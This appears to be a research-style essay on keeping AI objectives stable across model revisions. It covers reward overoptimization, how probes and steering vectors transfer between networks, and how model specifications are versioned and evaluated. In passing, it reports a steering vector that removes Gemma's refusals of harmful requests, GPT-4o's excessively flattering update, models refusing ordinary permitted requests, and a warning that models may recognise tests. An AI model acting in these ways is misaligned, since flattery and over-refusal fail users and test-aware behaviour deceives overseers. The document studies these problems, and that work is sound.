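Moderate optimization improves quality because it mostly replaces output 2 with output 1. Stronger optimization favours output 3. Marklund and colleagues call this pattern "Goldilocks' Law", and prove that under mild conditions some imperfect reward and some level of optimization will beat the starting point. Choosing *λ* is difficult because the designers can't see the row for true quality, and the reward keeps rising to the right. Limiting optimization also gives up some of what a capable AI could achieve, so Marklund and colleagues suggest the AI keep learning people's preferences as it works.

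Another reply is to be pessimistic about unfamiliar states. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions MOReL, a method that treats poorly understood transitions as if they led to a dead end. An agent could similarly give a low score to any state that *φ* translates with great uncertainty, such as the middle square of the corridor. This would protect against errors that show up as uncertainty, but it would not help if *φ* assigned 99% probability to the glass being diamond.

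People could also supply the map themselves, as administrators do. *Ontology identification* describes a hypothetical program that searches the AI's model for carbon by looking for things that bond to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. The designers could rerun it after every revision, without knowing in advance how the new model labels diamond. This requires a model that people understand well enough to search, so the page suggests restricting the AI to a transparent language of causes and objects. A capable AI could still look for worthless things that fit the description, but the designers could read and correct the description, which they may not be able to do with a map that the AI has learned.

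## Do concepts carry over from one neural network to its successor?

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which come without a published ontology. Anyone who wants to map one network's concepts to its successor's therefore has to learn the mapping by comparing how the two networks process the same inputs, without the concept names that help people match versions of an ontology.

### Probes and steering vectors

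Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word it processes. The list has 2,304 numbers in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in the larger Gemma 2 9B. The hundredth number in one model has no particular relation to the hundredth in the other.

Many concepts nevertheless seem to correspond to directions in this space of numbers. A probe is a direction that scores whether a concept is present. If *h* is the list of activations and *w* is the probe, the score is

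*w* · *h* = *w₁h₁* + *w₂h₂* + …

A steering vector is a direction *δ* that researchers add to a model's activations *h* to change its behaviour. A common way to make one is to average the activations over texts that have some property, such as favourable reviews, and subtract the average over texts that lack it.

A direction that detects a concept well may be poor at changing behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared many directions in three language models, allowing each the same disturbance to unrelated text. The best probes for truthfulness shifted the models towards true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference between the average activations for true and false answers did. In Gemma 3 12B, that difference steered well but was a weak probe, scoring a random true answer above a random false one only 60% of the time, when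 guessing would give 50%.

Both probe directions and steering directions matter for an objective. A utility function resembles a probe because it gives a score. But Turner's proposal for training a diamond-seeking AI depends on how the concept of diamond influences the AI's actions, which is closer to steering.

### The two transfer rules

Let *h*<sub>A</sub> be the old network's activations for some text and *h*<sub>B</sub> the new network's activations for the same text. Researchers often look for an affine map between them, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant:

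*h*<sub>B</sub> ≈ *M h*<sub>A</sub> + *b*.

They run many texts through both networks and choose *M* and *b* to make the errors small. They can fit a map in the other direction too:

*h*<sub>A</sub> ≈ *N h*<sub>B</sub> + *c*.

*N* is not exactly the inverse of *M*, which has no inverse if the two networks have different numbers of activations.

A steering vector moves forward along the map. If the old activations change from *h*<sub>A</sub> to *h*<sub>A</sub> + *δ*, the predicted new activations change by

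[*M*(*h*<sub>A</sub> + *δ*) + *b*] − [*M h*<sub>A</sub> + *b*] = *Mδ*.

The new steering vector is therefore *Mδ*, and the constant *b* cancels.

A probe needs the reverse map, because it has to score activations that the new network produces. Translating them into the old network's terms and applying the old probe gives

*w* · *h*<sub>A</sub> ≈ *w* · (*N h*<sub>B</sub> + *c*) = (*N*ᵀ*w*) · *h*<sub>B</sub> + *w* · *c*.

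The new probe is *N*ᵀ*w*, where *N*ᵀ is the transpose of *N* (*N* with its rows and columns exchanged). The term *w* · *c* shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which texts score highest.

This rule is a pullback. If *φ*(*h*<sub>B</sub>) = *N h*<sub>B</sub> + *c*, the new score is the old score evaluated at *φ*(*h*<sub>B</sub>), just as de Blanc's translated objective is *U*(*φ*(*s*)).

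A small example shows why the rules differ. Suppose each network has only two activations, and the new network stores the first at ten times its old size. An old state (3, 2) becomes (30, 2). The old probe (1, 1) gave the old state a score of 3 + 2 = 5. The probe rule changes the probe to (0.1, 1), which gives the new state the same score, 3 + 2 = 5. The steering rule would change it to (10, 1), which gives 300 + 2 = 302, almost all of it from the first activation. If the map is a pure rotation, the two rules give the same result.

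### From a smaller model to a larger one

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from related models of different sizes. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) jointly fitted two maps between the models' activations, one in each direction, with a penalty if translating activations to the other model and back changed them. De Blanc's *φ* and *ψ* work on a similar principle.

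Translating Gemma 2 2B's activations to the 9B model and back raised the 2B model's error in predicting the next word by less than 1%, but translating the 9B model's activations to the 2B model and back raised the 9B model's error by 13%. A pullback from a larger successor omits any distinction that is lost in translation to the old network, much as converting a fracture record to ICD-9 loses which side of the body was injured.

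Chen and colleagues tested probes on Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, two small models trained on the same data. They took probes from the 70m model and applied them, without retraining, to translated activations from the 160m model. Averaged over eight sets of texts, each sorted into two classes, these probes were about as accurate as ones trained directly on the larger model. Other probes, built from 1 to 50 selected features, beat probes built from randomly chosen features on most of the eight sets, but not all.

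Language steering gave more uneven results. For each target language, the researchers made a steering vector from 100 pairs of sentences in English and that language. They translated the vectors between the two Gemma 2 models and counted how often the models answered English prompts in the target language. The translated vectors worked on average, but the languages fell into two groups. In one group, a translated vector worked about as well as the model's own, and in the other it hardly worked at all. Translated vectors tended to work better for more common languages.

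The same paper compared features for meaning with features for sentence structure. The researchers had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but a different subject, so "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They counted features that responded to every version as structural and the rest as semantic. Between two sizes of GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. A feature for "diamond" would be semantic, so designers couldn't rely on the average to predict how well it would transfer.

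Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that an affine map should exist between any models that share a tokenizer (the program that divides text into pieces) and training data. Using 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts, they made a steering vector that stops Gemma 2 models from refusing harmful requests. The vector had the same effect after they translated it from the 2B model to the 9B model, or the reverse. They tested about 15 responses at each steering strength. On most of a wider set of multiple-choice tasks, translated vectors also closely matched the effects of the 9B model's own vectors.

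Bello and colleagues compute a translated vector as *Mδ* + *b*, although the constant *b* should cancel. Keeping *b* adds the same offset to every concept's vector, so the results don't test the transfer rule cleanly. They also leave open whether the method works across much larger gaps in model size, such as from 100 million parameters to 70 billion.

### Between unrelated families

A successor might have a different design and different training data, so experiments across model families are more relevant. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) starts with something closer to an ontology, a set of about 16,000 features from Gemma 2 2B, each with a short description such as "Dream-related phenomena and vivid experiences". The features came from an existing sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The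 researchers ran 500,000 passages through Gemma and a second model, then looked for the rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations.

They tested steering towards ten concepts, including gardening, video games, and dogs and cats, in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0 means that steering didn't make the concept more common in the output, and 100 means that every output expressed it:

| Layer of Llama | Llama's own steering vectors | Vectors translated from Gemma |
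|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 |

Translated vectors trailed Llama's own by 5.6 points on average, but by 14.4 points at layer 19, where Llama's own vectors worked best.

The method of fitting the map made a big difference. In a test of finding the right feature in Llama, where 1 means that it always came first, the rotation and ordinary linear regression both scored 0.85 with 10,000 passages. With 500,000, the rotation rose to 0.97 and regression fell to 0.03. These figures cover 454 features that had passed a check for reliable descriptions. For 100 randomly chosen Gemma features, Puri and colleagues measured how well the translated concept ranked passages, with most weight on the top of the ranking. The rotation scored between 0.36 and 0.49, much better than the 0.046 expected by chance but far from a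 perfect score of 1.

Sadeghi and Becker moved probes and steering vectors between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, which come from three different companies. They fitted the maps between models on neutral text, without concept labels. For truthfulness and sentiment, translated probes beat guessing by 81–91% as much as the receiving model's own probes did. Translated steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The probes' advantage is only a tendency, because the comparisons all involve the same three models and the two percentages measure different things.

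Using the wrong transfer rule could ruin the result:

| What moved | Correct rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probes into Gemma | 86–91% kept | −10% to 17% kept |
| Steering vectors out of Gemma | 62–81% kept | −13% to 7% kept |

A negative figure means that the probe did worse than guessing or the vector pushed the wrong way.

Even a translated probe that keeps 85% of the advantage over guessing can make many more mistakes than the new model's own probe. If the new model's own probe ranks 96% of pairs correctly, which is 46 points better than guessing, the translated probe ranks about 89% correctly, so the share of mistakes rises from 4% to 11%. The maps also fitted worst on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, where accuracy mattered most. They explained only 13–47% of the variation in activations on those texts, compared with 48–70% on neutral text.

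### Features that appear, disappear or change

Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, changes a network less than replacing it, and might be expected to leave most directions in place. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested this without any map. They trained steering vectors to improve a base model's answers to mathematics problems, then put the same vectors into fine-tuned versions of that model. The table gives the share of the gain that remained, compared with vectors trained on the fine-tuned version itself:

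| Version that received the base model's vectors | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to follow instructions | 94% | 55% | 74% |
| Trained for mathematics | 36% | 32% | not available |

Vectors from the 7B mathematics version made the 7B instruction-following version worse than it was without any vectors.

An improvement in behaviour doesn't prove that a concept has transferred, either. Sinii and colleagues also trained a vector for only the last layer of the 7B mathematics model. The vector mainly made the model begin with "To", and adding "To" to each prompt produced about three quarters of the improvement.

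Researchers can use a crosscoder to find which concepts a successor shares with the old model. A crosscoder describes both networks with one list of features, each of which has a direction in each network. If a feature's direction in the old network has zero length, the feature appears to be new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used this method to compare Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. With the standard training procedure, 3,176 features appeared only in the chat version, but most of them weren't specific to it. The procedure had shrunk their directions in the old network to zero or represented those directions through other features.

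A better procedure removed most of these false alarms and found features that did seem specific to the chat version, including one that responds when a user states something false. But it can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now responds to different inputs. The latter would be semantic drift inside a network, and an old probe could keep returning plausible scores after it happened. Minder and colleagues also mostly didn't explore features found only in the base model, where a lost concept would show up. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025), a study of the side effects of fine-tuning and deliberate unlearning, found signs that further training progressively suppressed or removed some of the original model's features.

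*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, reserving part of the feature list for each model. It found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. For many of the features specific to one model, even a separately trained linear map couldn't reproduce the effect in the other. This suggests that some concepts have no simple counterpart in the other model, although a more complicated map might find one. On artificial data, reserving features found more of the true differences but usually raised more false alarms.

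Accuracy tests can hide losses between versions. If an old model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and its successor answers 920, the successor could still fail on as many as 80 questions that the old model got right. The tests also don't measure some changes at all. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that comparing the two versions' features might have revealed this before release, but nobody has shown that it would have.

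### What an objective would need

In these experiments, the networks usually represent a concept differently but agree fairly well on what it covers. Gemma and Llama both learned about dogs from enormous amounts of text, and neither has learned anything that changes what counts as a dog. The results are therefore fairly encouraging about changes in how a network represents a concept, but they provide almost no evidence about concepts such as death, whose boundaries may have to change.

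A more relevant experiment could use a real scientific revision. Researchers could train one network on medical texts from before virologists identified hepatitis C, and its successor on those texts plus later ones. They would translate a probe for "non-A-non-B hepatitis" from the first network to the second and ask doctors to judge its scores on the cases that the discovery reclassified. A high average over all patients wouldn't be enough, because the discovery didn't change how most patients are classified.

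The original probe would also have to detect the intended concept, not something that usually accompanies it. Sadeghi and Becker built and tested their truthfulness probes on questions from the same collection, so they can't rule out that the probes partly reflect the style of those questions. Even a perfect translation would preserve any such mistake. Testers would therefore need to search for inputs with high translated scores and check whether the concept was present, since an AI maximizing the score would search for the same inputs.

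Finally, the translation would have to last through many updates. If each update kept 85% of a probe's advantage over guessing, and the losses compounded, only 52% would remain after four updates. Designers could avoid this compounding by keeping the original network and fitting a new map between it and each successor. But each successor might be less like the original than the one before, so they would have to retest the concept each time.

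## Can release rules for vocabularies protect written AI objectives?

Developers now write down much of what they want from a model in ordinary English. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft of a document on how the company's models should behave. Anthropic calls its similar document for Claude models a constitution. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training, to generate data and rank responses. According to Lawfare, Anthropic intends it for later versions of Claude as well as the current one.

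A later model can learn from the same written objective and still apply it differently, just as a new set of annotators might apply a vocabulary's unchanged definitions differently. Release rules for vocabularies could help with changes to the text, but changes in how models interpret it need other methods.

### How developers version these documents

OpenAI identifies each version of the Spec by its date. OpenAI's public repository holds the source text and an archive of every version since the second, which is dated 12 February 2025, so anyone can retrieve an old version, as the OBO Foundry requires for ontologies. In the version of 11 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) also told the model to follow the version used in its training and ignore all others, unless an instruction at the highest level directed otherwise. For example, a model that finds a newer Spec during a web search shouldn't adopt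 it.

The change records are less precise. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the main changes in prose and usually add that there were other minor edits and clarifications. After OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had the two versions compared. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that many passages had been moved or reworded piecemeal, though he considered the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

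Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023 and a new one in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic replaced the old version partly because Claude struggled to apply its guidelines to new situations. The new text relies more on principles and less on rigid rules. OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026, when *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a Spec organised around five values. These changes may help models in unfamiliar situations, but they also leave more of the meaning for the model to interpret.

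### Definitions that changed in place

OpenAI has altered definitions without giving the concepts new names. By 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had made these changes to the April text:

| Concept | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of authority | "Platform", which includes system messages | "Root", which excludes system messages |
| An instruction that doesn't apply | It conflicts with a higher instruction, or a later one supersedes it | The same, or the model suspects that it is a mistake |
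| Instructions in a tool's output, such as a web page | Ignore them unless a higher instruction explicitly delegates authority | The same, without the word "explicitly" |

OpenAI's release notes mention all three changes but describe the last two as clarifications. They would probably count as more than clarifications under the OBO Foundry's rule, which requires a new term when the referent changes. Removing "explicitly" allows a model to act on some web pages that it previously had to ignore.

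The notes describe the change from Platform to Root as a renaming that also raised the level above System. A vocabulary editor would call it a split, because system messages, the instructions that OpenAI adds to a conversation, used to belong to the Platform level and now have a lower level of their own. The original rule about versions let a system message tell the model to follow a different Spec. If a program replaced "platform" with "root" throughout the April text, a system message could no longer do this, because root instructions come only from the Spec and its detailed policies.

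An entry in the style of an OBO ontology would warn against this substitution. The codes here are invented:

```
id: SPEC:0012
name: obsolete platform-level instruction
is_obsolete: true
consider: SPEC:0045    root-level instruction
consider: SPEC:0046    system-level instruction
```

OpenAI's repository uses short tags, a little like these identifiers, to link passages of the Spec to the prompts that test them. But each tag marks a passage rather than a concept, and the repository's description includes no guarantee that a tag will keep its meaning when the passage changes.

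The OBO Foundry also asks editors to give advance notice of major rearrangements of a hierarchy, especially near the top. OpenAI made such a rearrangement when it raised Root above System, and its note described the change as already made.

A more recent change is harder to classify. In October 2026 OpenAI began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. If the two names mean the same thing, a `replaced_by` link would be enough. But OpenAI explained, in a note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, that the new name reflects a broader range of uses. The 2025 versions defined the assistant as the participant that the model plays in a conversation. If "GPT" also covers work outside conversations, every rule that mentions it now applies more widely. OpenAI may well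 want that, but a reader would need to know which rules it meant to extend.

Stable identifiers would take little work to add and would make such changes easier to find, but they would not detect a change in the model. OpenAI's Spec already discouraged flattery when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. The developers had changed the training, so comparing two versions of the Spec would not have revealed the problem.

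### How differently models read one specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for requests on which models disagree. They took 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations and had language models write requests that set two values against each other. In one request, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs.

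Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most of them.

Those figures partly reflect the different aims of four companies. For a closer test of one specification, Zhang and colleagues examined five OpenAI models. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the full Model Spec and voted on whether each answer complied. An answer failed if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous:

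| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The five models also differed in size and training, so some of their disagreements did not come from how they interpreted the Spec. The judges provide clearer evidence about interpretation, because they assessed the same 5,000 answers against the same text. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on 68–77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

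In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model refused. The two judges, Gemini and Claude, disagreed about the refusal, though both relied on real passages in the Spec. Gemini accepted it because the Spec lets a model push back against requests that harm the user's interests, while Claude objected because the Spec lets users transform their own material.

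The requests were designed to be difficult, so models probably disagree less in everyday use. Newer models may also agree more often than these did. But Zhang and colleagues traced some failures to contradictions in the Spec, and even a more capable model can't follow two contradictory rules at once.

### Example cases as type specimens

Taxonomists use a preserved specimen to anchor a species' name while its description changes. A worked example could anchor a term in a specification in the same way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec's examples usually pair a compliant answer with a non-compliant one, often on a request near an important boundary. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer provides it, and the non-compliant one first demands an ethical justification. If a later model lectures this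 user, it has departed from the intended meaning of "non-judgmental", even if it can defend its interpretation well.

An example settles only one case, though. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, which they considered inconsistent with the tobacco example. A critic could reply that a tobacco business plan needn't contain false medical claims, while the essay almost certainly would. The tobacco example can't settle whether models should write the essay, but a second example about persuasive writing on a disputed medical question could.

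The choice of examples therefore matters more than their number. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 Spec have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If a request is illegal, dangerous and against the user's interests, a refusal is correct under almost any reading of the rules, so the example can't show which reading a successor has adopted. A more useful example would involve only one of those problems.

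### Judging old and new models on the same cases

Statisticians who code the same deaths under two classifications can separate a change in coding from a change in mortality. Developers could similarly give two models the same requests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test at OpenAI that comes close to this. It has 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in OpenAI's Model Spec. At least one researcher reviewed each prompt and its short marking guide. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median score was at least 6.

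| Model | Compliance with the Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often similar requests occur. They also point out that the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models, which would lower those models' scores. OpenAI considers this effect small but doesn't give a figure for it.

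Full double coding would measure the effect by grading both models against both versions of the Spec. These results are invented:

| | Graded by the old Spec | Graded by the new Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 85% | 76% |
| New model | 80% | 88% |

The left-hand column shows that the new model is worse at what the developers originally asked for, though the right-hand column alone would suggest that compliance had risen by 12 points. The decline is fine if the developers meant to change the objective, but it is a warning if they thought they had only clarified it.

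Scores may also shift if a company replaces its grading model, even when the Spec and the answers stay the same, as the gap between Zhang and colleagues' judges suggests. Developers should therefore keep the old grader or have both graders mark a shared set of answers. A grader from another company would also help. GPT-5 Thinking, which had the highest score in OpenAI's test, may have approved some answers because it shared the same misreading. The marking guides reduce this risk, since people checked them against hypothetical answers they had labelled themselves.

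As with other accuracy tests, a good average can hide new failures, so developers would need to publish results for each prompt to show whether a particular concept had shifted.

### Tests before and after release

Database administrators keep an old structure until they know the new one works. AI developers can similarly release a model gradually and keep its predecessor available. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deployment, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Rollback is therefore practical, although a count of flagged content would miss many changes in meaning.

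Going back gets harder once a company retires the old model. OpenAI gave 90 days' notice before retiring o3 in ChatGPT, but only 30 before retiring GPT-4.5. When it retired the GPT-5.1 models, existing conversations continued automatically on newer ones. This resembles SNOMED CT's version of "replaced by", where the successor is close but not equivalent. In SNOMED CT, however, clinicians are supposed to review the substitution.

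Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 24 November 2026 the company updated `chat-latest`, a name that always leads to a recent ChatGPT model. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for production use instead. A company that tests whether a model follows its instructions should record the exact model it tested, since a result for `chat-latest` may not apply a month later.

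Developers can also use tests to decide whether to release a model. Guo and Wolfe say OpenAI has long used more detailed tests of safety and capabilities to inform such decisions, and they describe the Model Spec test as a complement to these. They give no minimum score that a model must reach on the Model Spec test before release. Even with one, the test could miss a subtle shift in how a model interprets "harm" or "authorized", because it averages fewer than three prompts per point it covers.

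In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan proposes that developers publish test results for every behaviour in their specifications, or explain why they have none. They could also say which measurements after release might lead to a rollback. Outsiders could then tell whether a company had followed the rule it announced in advance.

### Objections and replies

Example cases cover only situations that somebody foresaw. The search by Zhang and colleagues partly solves this. It finds difficult cases by looking for disagreement between models, and developers could add the most informative ones to the Spec. But it can't find a mistake that every model makes. It also starts from values in present-day conversations, so it wouldn't produce questions that depend on a distinction nobody has made yet, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon before isotopes were known. When such a distinction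 appears, developers would have to add examples and have people decide the new cases.

A model may also learn the test cases. OpenAI publishes its prompts, which lets outsiders criticise them but also makes them more likely to end up in training data. Developers could publish one set of cases to fix the meaning of the Spec, and keep another set secret to test whether the model has learned that meaning. Keeping cases secret won't help if the model can tell that it is being tested. Chan warns that the relevant behaviour could become harder to elicit as models get better at recognising their situation, and suggests monitoring after release.

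Revisions may also come faster than people can review them. The Spec has been manageable so far, with five announced updates between September 2025 and October 2026, but models change more often. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of OpenAI's 596 prompts, checking one new model would take about 50 hours. Reviewers could save most of that time by reading only the answers whose grades had changed, plus a random sample of the rest in case the grader had missed something. This would work less well for long tasks, where one answer may consist of thousands of actions.

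Finally, freezing a term can preserve a mistake. The OBO Foundry's rule partly avoids this because it fixes what an old term means without requiring anyone to keep using it. Developers can retire a bad rule and write a better one under a new identifier. They should record the reason, as Ceusters and Smith recommended for ontologies, because a retired rule may have become unnecessary rather than been wrong. For example, OpenAI used to advise models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but later models learned to do so without the advice.

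The reason for a change matters even more when a model and its specification disagree. OpenAI treats training that teaches behaviour contrary to the Spec as a serious bug, and fixes it by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sensible if the model's behaviour reveals a badly written rule. But if developers change it because retraining is difficult, they are altering the objective to fit the model's behaviour. Chan also warns that pressure to demonstrate compliance could lead developers to make their specifications vaguer or leave out difficult requirements. A vague rule would pass most of the tests described here, because almost any answer would comply with it. Reviewers should therefore check whether a revised rule still excludes the answers marked wrong in the old examples.
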